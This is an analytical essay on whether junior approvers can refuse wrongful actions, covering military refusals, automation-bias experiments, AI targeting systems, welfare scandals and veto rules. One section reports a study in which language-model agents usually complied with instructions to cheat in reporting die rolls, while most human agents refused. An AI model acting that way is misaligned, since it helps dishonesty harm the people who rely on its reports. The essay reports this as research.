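### A check on force, or a veto for pilots?

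People who admire these refusals see them as a check on wrongful force. A pilot can refuse before the bombs fall, whereas courts and voters usually act afterwards, if at all. In *From Zionist Dream to Dissent*, an interview with Shanmugathas (2024), the 2003 signer Shapira describes the letter as "not very radical". The pilots had only stated a limit on what they would do.

Critics answer that people with rare skills shouldn't be able to overrule a government that everyone else helped to elect. Some of the angriest criticism of the 2014 letter came from veterans of the same unit. In The Forward's *Behind the Uproar Over Israeli Reservists Who Refuse To Spy on Palestinians*, one former commander said it was wrong to refuse in a country struggling to preserve its democratic values. Another said he would have court-martialled the signers, who he said had used secret information to promote a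 political agenda.

This objection is strongest against the 2023 threat. Those reservists were using their value to the air force to influence a law about courts, rather than refusing to do something they thought wrong. They could fairly reply that nobody owes a government voluntary service, and that they had agreed to risk their lives for a democracy. But if a thousand pilots may bargain this way over the courts, others may do so over taxes or settlements.

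The same method serves opposite causes. When Israel prepared to remove its settlers from Gaza in 2005, prominent rabbis told soldiers to refuse to take part, and a small number refused. More recently, some religious men have said they can't serve alongside women. Israelinfo reported that in June 2026, 257 women reserve officers petitioned the army to resist the campaign against women's service. If soldiers had a general right to refuse, some would use it for causes that its supporters oppose.

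The objection is weaker against the 2003 letter, because refusing in advance gives commanders time to find another pilot and so leaves the government in control. Halutz, however, said he couldn't understand how anyone could refuse an order in advance. The letter also condemned the whole occupation, which made it easier to dismiss as politics. Lieutenant Colonel Avner Raanan, a decorated signer, replied that Halutz himself had praised the settlements at a party convention while in uniform.

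It is even weaker against a petition, because a petition leaves every decision with the government. Punishing petitioners as if they had refused orders also gives soldiers one less reason to stop at a petition rather than go on to refuse.

Military discipline can't settle the question by itself, since Xu's prosecutors also complained that he had put personal opinion above orders. The Israeli government has a better claim to obedience because voters can remove it, but most of the Palestinians its air force was bombing couldn't vote in Israeli elections.

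### What did the refusals stop?

The four Israeli challenges in the table drew a great deal of attention, but none is known to have stopped an operation. Some effects may be hidden, since a commander can quietly drop a mission for fear that his pilots will refuse it.

The best evidence of a wider influence comes from Dov Weisglass, a senior adviser to Prime Minister Ariel Sharon. In 2004 he explained why Sharon had decided to withdraw from Gaza, and he listed the letters from pilots and officers among the pressures on the government, according to The Forward's *Sharon’s Senior Adviser Says Peace Process Is Frozen*. He also mentioned a stagnant economy, international pressure and a rival peace plan, so the letters were at most one cause among several. He added that the withdrawal was meant to prevent a political process with the Palestinians, which is unlikely to be what the pilots had hoped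 for.

In the clearest case of a refusal that stopped a strike, one lieutenant acted alone rather than through a joint letter. In January 2003 suicide bombers killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, and the government told the army to list targets for retaliation. Israel National News reported that the lieutenant, an intelligence officer, held back information about a leading potential target until it was too late to attack. He said he wanted to prevent injury to innocent Palestinians. The army removed him from his post but let him keep his rank.

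The lieutenant had none of the pilots' fame. He succeeded because the strike depended on his information and nobody realised in time that he was withholding it. That secrecy also makes his refusal the hardest to reconcile with civilian control, because his superiors couldn't overrule a decision they didn't know he had made. Halutz, by contrast, could replace a pilot who had announced his refusal.

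## Is a machine's recommendation harder to challenge than a superior's order?

The Israeli pilots who signed the 2003 letter knew whose orders they were refusing, but a person who approves a machine's recommendations may never receive anything that sounds like an order. Software marks a building, and the approver chooses between two buttons while a superior expects the queue to be empty by the end of the shift.

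Taken by itself, software should be easier to contradict than a captain. Fischer and Orasanu's work on pilots suggests that correcting a colleague is insulting, but disputing a risk score insults no one, and software doesn't write the subordinate's performance review.

An approver who keeps rejecting the software's recommendations is questioning the judgement of the senior people who chose the system, paid for it and told staff to use it. Even when the underlying record is as old as the one for the school in Minab, the output also looks expert, because it may draw on more data than anyone could read in a week.

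Paperwork can add to both pressures, because approvers usually have to give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for approving it. Suppose an approver gets 60 recommendations in a shift and doubts six of them. If each rejection takes ten minutes to write up, rejecting all six takes an hour, while approving them takes six clicks. She might approve them all to save time, even if she neither trusts the software nor fears her boss.

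Experiments have found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including when other evidence contradicts it. They have also found the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the advice is better.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed that a machine may need to do very little to change someone's mind. Participants played a drone operator and read a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they briefly saw eight images, each labeled as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its label, and the participant had to remember which label it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the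 participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% of the time in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, in the second.

Some of this was sensible, since it makes sense to switch when you disagree with an adviser who is right more often than you are. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and they got no feedback on either's performance. They also tended to give up the answers they were least sure of. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent, even though it had told them it could be wrong.

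Participants therefore seem to have deferred out of trust more than obedience. The more intelligent they thought the robot was, the more often they deferred to it. A humanlike manner added very little, since people still reversed themselves 65.1% of the time when a plain machine displayed its answers in a text box. But nobody in the experiment played a superior who wanted the missile fired, so it can't show how people respond when a machine they trust and a superior both favor firing.

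People defer to a recommendation less often when they can check the answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a guide to telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then ten aircraft to identify in a few seconds each. A human analyst or an AI offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most.

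Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more. That is plausible, but few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. The survey was also done in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the groups would look very different today.

### How officers and cadets respond

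In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every aircraft against the guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

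So these future officers were fairly hard to mislead, at least about aircraft they could see. Their training may be the reason, but people who choose West Point may also differ from other students in ways the study didn't measure.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discounted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The numbers probably don't support this. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials with or without a contradiction, and the paper's count is 516. The count therefore seems to include cadets who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer, which would mean that agreement was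 recorded as rejection.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) offers better evidence of aversion to machine recommendations. In its experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns against relying too much on a single study.

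The gap between human and machine disappeared when participants got more detailed information. That is good if the details let an approver judge the case for herself, but less good if they only make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, because reluctance to trust the system would have protected the people in the building. The study also measures only which source people prefer, so it doesn't show how often they would reject a recommendation from either with a commander waiting.

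Trainee officers in Australia seem to have taken little notice of AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 54 trainees watch filmed encounters as if through the sight of a remote gun. A person appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those AI software would produce, but the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected the clips were too clear, so they blurred them and tested another 27 trainees, with the same result.

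These samples were small, especially the second, so the labels may have had some effect. But the finding fits the others. The Australian trainees could see the person holding the camera, and the West Point cadets could see the aircraft. Participants in the drone experiment had only a fading memory of an image, and they gave way most of the time. An approver who sees a name and a score, with no independent source to check, is much more like the drone participants.

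A machine's advice may be easier to challenge on moral grounds. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed it blindly, though people who do that may not realise it. However, targeting software usually just identifies a target, without offering moral advice.

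### A robot in Milgram's laboratory

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether a robot has less power than a person to make people do something they think is wrong, as it should if people follow machines mainly because machines seem competent. In a shortened version of Milgram's experiment, 20 people took orders from a robot and 20 from a professor. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 in each group pressed all ten switches, and the others refused only near the end.

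With groups that small, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The participants also knew that a university had put the robot there, so they may have been deferring to the university rather than to the robot. That makes the experiment more relevant to approvers, whose software also has an institution's backing.

Robots have been less successful than humans at making people do boring work. In a 2025 study described by SWPS University, participants had to keep changing file extensions, and 63% obeyed a robot supervisor compared with 75% who obeyed a human. They took 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which a coach urged people to go on practising a difficult visual search after they had asked to stop. People complied less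 with a robot coach than with a human one, including in a second group drawn from an organisation with a strict chain of command.

A machine on its own therefore probably has somewhat less authority than a human superior. But none of these experiments compared a superior's order, a machine's recommendation, and a machine's recommendation that a superior has told people to use. Most approvers face the third, which is probably the hardest to challenge because the approver has to both doubt the machine's competence and risk her superior's displeasure.

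### The Patriot shootdowns

Two days into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard, after their system identified it as an incoming radar-destroying missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the crew acted on the system's recommendation and believed they were defending themselves. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements.

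The crews may well have trusted the system too much, but the Army had left them ill-prepared to question it. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that the officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. It also called for a way for controllers to talk directly to aircraft. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly. Horowitz and Kahn add that the normal practice was to rely on the automated settings.

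An officer who refused to fire would therefore have had to reject the computer's classification and depart from normal practice, with very little time to think. The danger to the crew themselves made refusal harder. They might have died if they had held fire and the missile had been real, which gave them a reason to believe the computer. In a cockpit, by contrast, a first officer's fear for his life is a reason to challenge the captain.

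CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats the Patriot missile system as a case of automation bias that comes from an organisation's policies and procedures. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, and neither suggests that braver lieutenants would have been enough to solve the problem.

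Always overruling the computer isn't a safe rule either. It might have spared the Tornado, but it wouldn't have stopped the US warship Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

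### Twenty seconds a name

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. Its sources were Israeli intelligence officers, and one recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving it. Lavender marked more than 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

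One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. An officer who insists on ten minutes is therefore challenging the pace of the whole operation as well as the individual name. If every reviewer did the same, the military would need 30 times as many reviewers or would have to attack far fewer people.

The Israeli military rejected +972's account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE states the military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, but this principle doesn't determine how long anyone spends on the decision.

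Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post to argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, quick approvals may have been a policy more than a bias. An analyst who slowed down would then have been disagreeing with her commanders about acceptable risk, and training about automation bias would not have helped her. War on the Rocks (2026) makes a similar argument, that doctrine, command climate and how an institution evaluates people determine whether those people treat judgement as a duty or as friction.

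A bigger flow of targets can weaken restraint even if every recommendation is accurate. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. An approver who checks each file carefully might find no reason to refuse any of them and still help destroy far more of a city than her predecessors did.

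### When almost nobody overrides

Override rates are available for two civilian systems in Spain. VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Police officers accept its rating about 95% of the time, according to a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation. RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or turn violent. Staff have reportedly changed its rating in only about 3% of cases.

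Some of the decisions behind these figures were probably rubber-stamped, but others may not have been. Police officers could raise a VioGén rating but not lower it, so the 95% may include cases where an officer thought the rating was too high and couldn't change it. And if the ratings are usually right, a careful officer should usually accept them.

An override rate mixes up two different things. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the approver's own judgement already matches the recommendation, and let *s* be the share of the remaining cases in which she goes along with it anyway. Then:

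override rate = (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

The table shows two imaginary offices that each handle 100 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Approver already agreed | 95 | 70 |
| Disagreed but approved | 0 | 25 |
| Disagreed and overrode | 5 | 5 |

Both offices have an override rate of 5%. Approvers in Office A always act on their own judgement (*s* is zero), while those in Office B abandon theirs in five disagreements out of six.

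To tell the offices apart, an agency would have to record what approvers think before they see the recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases. The drone and aircraft experiments did this. Recording these judgments shows how often people change their minds, though it doesn't stop them from doing so.

It still wouldn't show whether they were right to change their minds. To judge that, the agency needs to know how often the software is wrong, but outcomes can be misleading. If VioGén gives a woman a high risk rating and police protection keeps her attacker away, the rating may look like a false alarm. Exercises with planted errors avoid this problem.

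A further test could separate trust in the software from fear of superiors. The agency could randomly stop requiring a written reason for some rejections, and hide some approvers' decisions from their managers. If rejections rose when no written reason was required, the approvers had been avoiding the work of writing one. If rejections rose when managers couldn't see the decisions, the approvers had been worried about their managers. If neither change had an effect, the approvers probably believed the software.

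### Would an AI agent refuse?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gives organisations that doubt their approvers a reason not to replace those approvers, or the people who carry out their decisions, with AI. In one task, participants told an agent, either a person or a language model, how to report the results of die rolls, and higher reported numbers earned more money. When the instructions called for outright cheating, most of the human agents refused, while the AI agents usually complied. Explicit prohibitions made the AI agents comply less, but usually didn't stop them entirely.

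Developers have since replaced the models in that study, and newer ones may refuse more often. The human result is still encouraging, especially compared with Milgram's, because many people refused a plain instruction to do something they could see was dishonest.

But approvers rarely get an instruction that plain. The human agents had no expert system output showing the false numbers as correct, no queue, and no boss who could end their careers. Their refusals are better evidence for keeping people in the jobs that carry out an action than for relying on one person to approve it. Petrov could contradict his computers partly because other people would still have had to act before a false alarm led to a launch. If an army replaced its analysts and pilots with AI agents, it would lose most of the people who might refuse and keep only the approver, who sees the least of the target.

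## What would refusal cost a low-ranking approver, and would it stop the action?

An approver who refuses could lose her career, and a colleague could still sign the same form. How much she suffers for refusing depends mainly on how her superiors treat people who object, but whether her refusal stops the action depends more on how the procedure handles a rejected case.

### Objecting to the boat strikes

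In September 2025 the US military began killing people on boats that it said were smuggling drugs. A year later, at least 68 strikes had killed 223 people, according to *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026). Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were murders under international law. The Trump administration says the strikes are lawful because the United States is in an armed conflict with the traffickers.

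Anyone who takes part therefore faces some risk whether they obey or refuse. A court might hold a soldier responsible for obeying an order she knew to be manifestly unlawful. But refusing an order that the military considers lawful can bring immediate punishment and end a career, as Campbell notes. The people who would punish a refusal also write her appraisals, while a trial for obeying is years away and may never happen.

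Much more senior people objected without stopping the campaign. NBC News reported in November 2025 that higher officials had overruled the top military lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region, after he warned that the strikes might be illegal. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who was in charge of the command, announced in October 2025 that he would retire, less than a year into the job. News reports described tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the strikes, though Holsey didn't publicly give that as his reason. Hegseth had fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, saying he didn't want roadblocks to the president's orders. A lieutenant who has followed these events could reasonably conclude that her own legal objection would have little effect.

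In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or in intelligence posted a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. The video restated existing law, which most troops in the Amherst survey already knew. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to reduce his retirement rank and pension. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge blocked the action against Kelly while his lawsuit continued.

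Kelly's success in court offers little reassurance to an approver. He had a Senate seat, good lawyers and national publicity, and the judge ruled for him partly because he had retired. Courts let the military restrict the speech of serving members far more than that of retirees. Serving troops may also have learned from the episode that repeating the law accurately can get someone investigated.

Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation. If so, an approver several ranks below them needs that protection even more.

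Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon official who spoke about the outdated no-strike lists, gave Campbell a more hopeful account. Bryant, who had controlled hundreds of air strikes before joining the Pentagon office, said that intelligence staff, controllers, commanders and lawyers can all take part in a planned strike, and "anyone can raise a hand". That may well be true of the teams he worked in, but people need to know enough to object. A veteran in the same article points out that a door gunner may know only that the people below are supposed to be traffickers.

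### Colleen Taylor and Robodebt

Civil servants don't risk a court-martial for objecting, so refusing should be easier in an enforcement office than in the military. Two welfare scandals suggest that this helps less than one would hope, because staff can give warnings that still don't stop the action.

From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't prove what she had earned each fortnight, the department's software spread her annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits, earning nothing. The software would record her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have left A$13,000 unreported while on benefits. Unless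 she could find her old payslips, she would get a demand for money she didn't owe.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, saw that it was raising debts without the checks that officers like her had once made, and that many of the debts were wrong. She raised this with her managers, and in early 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, setting out the faults in detail. She later told a royal commission that the department was in effect stealing from the people it was supposed to serve.

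Taylor had noticed the problem, doubted that her superiors had it under control and told the most senior official in the department. Few juniors in the cockpit and hospital research came close to doing all this. But the scheme ran until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The Federal Court later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

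Some superiors fall between the captain who would pull up at once and the commander who wants the bombing. They don't want the error, but they do want what it produces. Nobody in government had set out to bill people for money they didn't owe, but the scheme was supposed to save a great deal of money, and much of that money came from the error. According to the royal commission's report (2023), lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. In 2018 a law firm reached a similar conclusion in a draft opinion, but the department never had it finalised. So Taylor was telling her superiors about a mistake that some officials had reason not to look at closely.

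Refusing to process the cases would have achieved even less than writing to Campbell did. The new system was designed to let software raise a debt without an officer's judgement, so raising one did not require Taylor's consent.

### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen was a senior legal adviser in the benefits branch of the Dutch tax authority, so she had more standing than Taylor. In 2014 the branch had cut off childcare benefits for about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency, because it suspected the agency of fraud. Many of them had done nothing wrong or had made small paperwork mistakes, and the authority demanded that they repay everything they had received.

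Palmen studied the case after a court ruling went against the authority. In a memo of 13 March 2017, she told the branch's management that it had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Management didn't follow her advice. She later told a parliamentary committee that her superiors then kept her out of the case.

The warning was timely and direct. It came from a specialist whose job was to give legal advice, and she stated both the problem and the remedy. That August the national ombudsman also publicly recommended compensation. But neither of them could make the authority pay, and the people who could would have had to admit that they had wronged hundreds of families. In November 2019 an official advisory committee reached much the same conclusion as Palmen, and the government agreed to compensate this group only after that. By then it was clear that the authority had also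 treated tens of thousands of other parents harshly.

The memo became public only in 2020. The parliamentary committee's report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, led to the government's resignation in January 2021. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating the victims, a career recovery that hardly anyone could count on.

(The Dutch authority also used a risk-scoring algorithm to select benefit claims for checks, and this is why the scandal comes up so often in debates about AI. The case in Palmen's memo began with a team of human fraud investigators.)

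### Three minutes a target

Taylor and Palmen at least had weeks to write down what was wrong. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn declaration about the 2026 war with Iran by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said AI had helped the military fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours.

Over 96 hours (5,760 minutes), that is one target every 2.9 minutes. The time available for each decision depends on how many people shared the work, which isn't public. The figures below are illustrative and assume that approvers work around the clock in shifts and do nothing except review targets.

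| Approvers on duty at any moment | Time per target if one person reviews it | If three people each review it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes | 19 minutes |

Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the Minab strike. Ten people each working 12 hours a day could have spent about 14 minutes on each of the 2,000 targets, while one person working the same hours would have had less than a minute and a half.

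These numbers could easily mislead in either direction. Planners had probably chosen and reviewed many of the targets long before the war, so the 96 hours may not reflect how long anyone thought about them. But old reviews go out of date, as the review of the Minab target had. People also spend part of a real shift eating, attending briefings and waiting for the computer.

Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts, and that AI can go through it much faster. Software that finds a recent photograph of a school playground, for example, would make an approver's few minutes much more useful.

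The lack of time for review also seems to be partly a choice. Spending a full hour on each of 2,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, which 42 people on 12-hour shifts could complete in four days. Training 42 qualified reviewers isn't trivial, and some targets move before an hour is up, but 42 is a small number of people compared with the force needed to hit 2,000 targets.

When staffing is thin, refusing also burdens the approver's colleagues. If she is alone on duty and spends half an hour writing up one objection, ten more targets will be waiting when she finishes.

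### Fifty wrong recommendations

A hypothetical case in which software makes 50 wrong recommendations, such as labelling schools as barracks, can show where warnings get lost. The rates here are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them in a strike cell.

| Step | Assumed rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The approver notices something wrong | 1 in 2 | 25 |
| She doubts that anyone else has it under control | 3 in 5 | 15 |
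| She says so | 3 in 5 | 9 |
| Her superior takes it in | 2 in 3 | 6 |
| The action stops | 1 in 2 | 3 |

None of these rates is terrible, but 47 of the 50 mistakes still go ahead. If training made every approver who had doubts speak up, the number stopped would rise only from three to five. If approvers instead noticed every mistake, it would rise to six. If a spoken objection automatically stopped the action, without anyone having to hear or accept it, the number would be nine.

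An automatic stop does best here partly because it removes two steps, and different assumptions would change the ranking. It might also make approvers more reluctant to object, since each objection would have greater consequences. But even if they objected half as often, they would stop 4.5 cases on average, compared with three without the automatic stop.

The table assumes a superior who doesn't want to bomb a school. If he wants the strike and gives way to only one objection in 20, the six objections that reach him would stop an average of 0.3 strikes. If every approver spoke up, the average would rise to 0.5.

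### Five approvers, two rules

As another illustration, suppose that a wrongful action needs approval and that five people could be asked, each of whom would independently refuse with a probability of 0.1.

If any one of them can block the action, it goes ahead only if all five approve:

P(stopped) = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If a refused case simply passes to the next person, it stops only if all five refuse:

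P(stopped) = 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

So the same five people, equally willing to refuse, stop the action 41% of the time under one rule and 0.001% of the time under the other. An organisation that wants to know whether its approvers can affect the outcome should probably check its routing software before assessing their characters.

Real approvers aren't independent, because they read the same file and work for the same commander. One simple way to allow for this is to say that in some share *c* of cases all five make an identical decision, and in the rest they decide separately. With refusal probability *p*:

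P(stopped if any one can block) = *cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)

P(stopped if refusals pass on) = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*⁵

| | Any one can block | Refused cases pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 41% | 0.001% |
| Identical decisions half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Identical decisions every time | 10% | 10% |
| Independent, but one of the five never refuses | 34% | 0% |
| Independent, but all five refuse only 1% of the time | 5% | 0.00000001% |

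When approvers judge cases alike, their veto is weaker, because five people who always agree are no better than one. But passing a case on is also less hopeless, because whatever persuades the first approver to refuse may persuade the others.

Hand-picking staff does the most damage when a refused case passes to another approver, because the commander then needs only one person who always signs, however willing the other four are to refuse. If any one approver can veto the action, he would have to replace nearly everyone. That is harder to do quietly, though the bottom row shows how well it works if he manages it.

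### What did US policy require in late 2026?

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not clearly define "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

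US diplomats say the vagueness is deliberate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes their argument that a system for shooting down drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city. That argument is sensible but limited. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, the diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", a standard an approver could meet by looking at a screen in good faith for ten seconds.

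On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The latest version known to be public is from January 2023. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target* (Wondrasek, 2026), an explainer published five days after the deadline, still treats the 2023 wording as the rule.

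The memorandum directs the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping the systems controllable and consistent with the chain of command. It makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties but gives an operator no right to withhold approval. According to speculation in Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the human-judgment requirement for non-lethal or lower-risk systems.

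Even a much stricter directive might not cover most approvers, because it governs weapons, and software that recommends a target usually isn't one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing the definition to include such software. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, sees the same gap and also thinks officials should stop promising "a human in the loop", since the phrase sets no minimum for what the human has to contribute.

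In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official still promises that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But Wondrasek, citing a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that includes systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The Pentagon hasn't released the text, so it's hard to say how widely this applies.

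If the report is right, a strike no longer needs an approver's signature and goes ahead unless she vetoes it. An approver who froze or couldn't make up her mind would once have stopped the strike, at least for the moment, but would now let it proceed. Anything that keeps juniors quiet would therefore make the strike more likely to go ahead.

An October report by a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (described in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

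Congress may add firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require that operators be able to intervene in or end an attack, and that records show how a system selected its targets. The bill would also set up a database of failures and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. If the database included strikes that were called off because someone had doubts, researchers could begin to estimate how often doubts stop a strike.

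### Which remedies would help?

A binding veto does best in both calculations, but it also blocks actions that should go ahead. If each of five approvers wrongly refuses 2% of sound strikes, together they block nearly 10% of them, or about 190 of 2,000 targets. Some of those targets might be missile launchers about to fire. Commanders are unlikely to accept this, and it isn't obvious that they should.

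A reasonable compromise is to let any approver put an action on hold until a named senior officer has read her objection and signed an override. He could do this within a minute if troops were under attack. A determined commander could still get his strike, so the hold would mainly catch errors, but he would have to sign the decision himself, knowing her objection. In Uruzgan, Captain Cowan's advice persuaded his own commander but never reached the man who ordered the strike. A hold there might have saved more than 20 lives.

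The hold would fail if the software could send the case to another junior approver. A ban on rerouting therefore has to apply to the target as well as the form. Otherwise someone could resubmit the same building under a new number on the next shift, when the approver who refused it is asleep. The ban also has to cover staffing, because a commander could reroute all of the approver's future cases by transferring her.

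*The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) proposes protected reporting, in which an officer with a serious constitutional concern would put it in writing to the commander and copy an inspector general. The commander would keep control of the decision. The proposal covers lawful orders that seem to damage the constitution, because officers already have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful ones. It would suit the many approvers who see one file at a time and can't tell whether it belongs to a pattern.

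Section 1034, a federal law, already protects service members who take concerns to Congress or an inspector general. But it protects only the communication, so an approver who reports a strike and then refuses to approve it could still be punished for refusing. The protection also depends on inspectors general who can act independently, and in January 2025 Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

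Reporting channels wouldn't have helped Taylor much, because the message had already reached the top. They might have helped Palmen if an outside body had received her memo and been free to publish it.

The easiest remedy is to make approval and rejection take equal work. Wondrasek describes proposals by Eli Talbert that would require a one-sentence reason and hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. If every approval or rejection required a sentence that took 20 seconds to write, an approver with 60 recommendations would spend 20 minutes a shift writing them, and would no longer save an hour by approving the six she doubted. Equal paperwork would not help an approver who is afraid of her commander. Many approvers would also soon paste in the same sentence each time, so someone would have to test them with planted errors.

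Talbert also wants to separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorises the attack. People are probably better at judging work that isn't their own, but they also know less about it, and the Uruzgan screeners showed how easily one team's doubts can fail to reach another.

### A veto that hardly anyone uses

If approvers have a veto but almost never use it, its defenders can fairly argue that it may still delay wrongful actions, deter them and create witnesses. They can also fairly argue that a low override rate doesn't prove much, although critics would say the veto is just for show.

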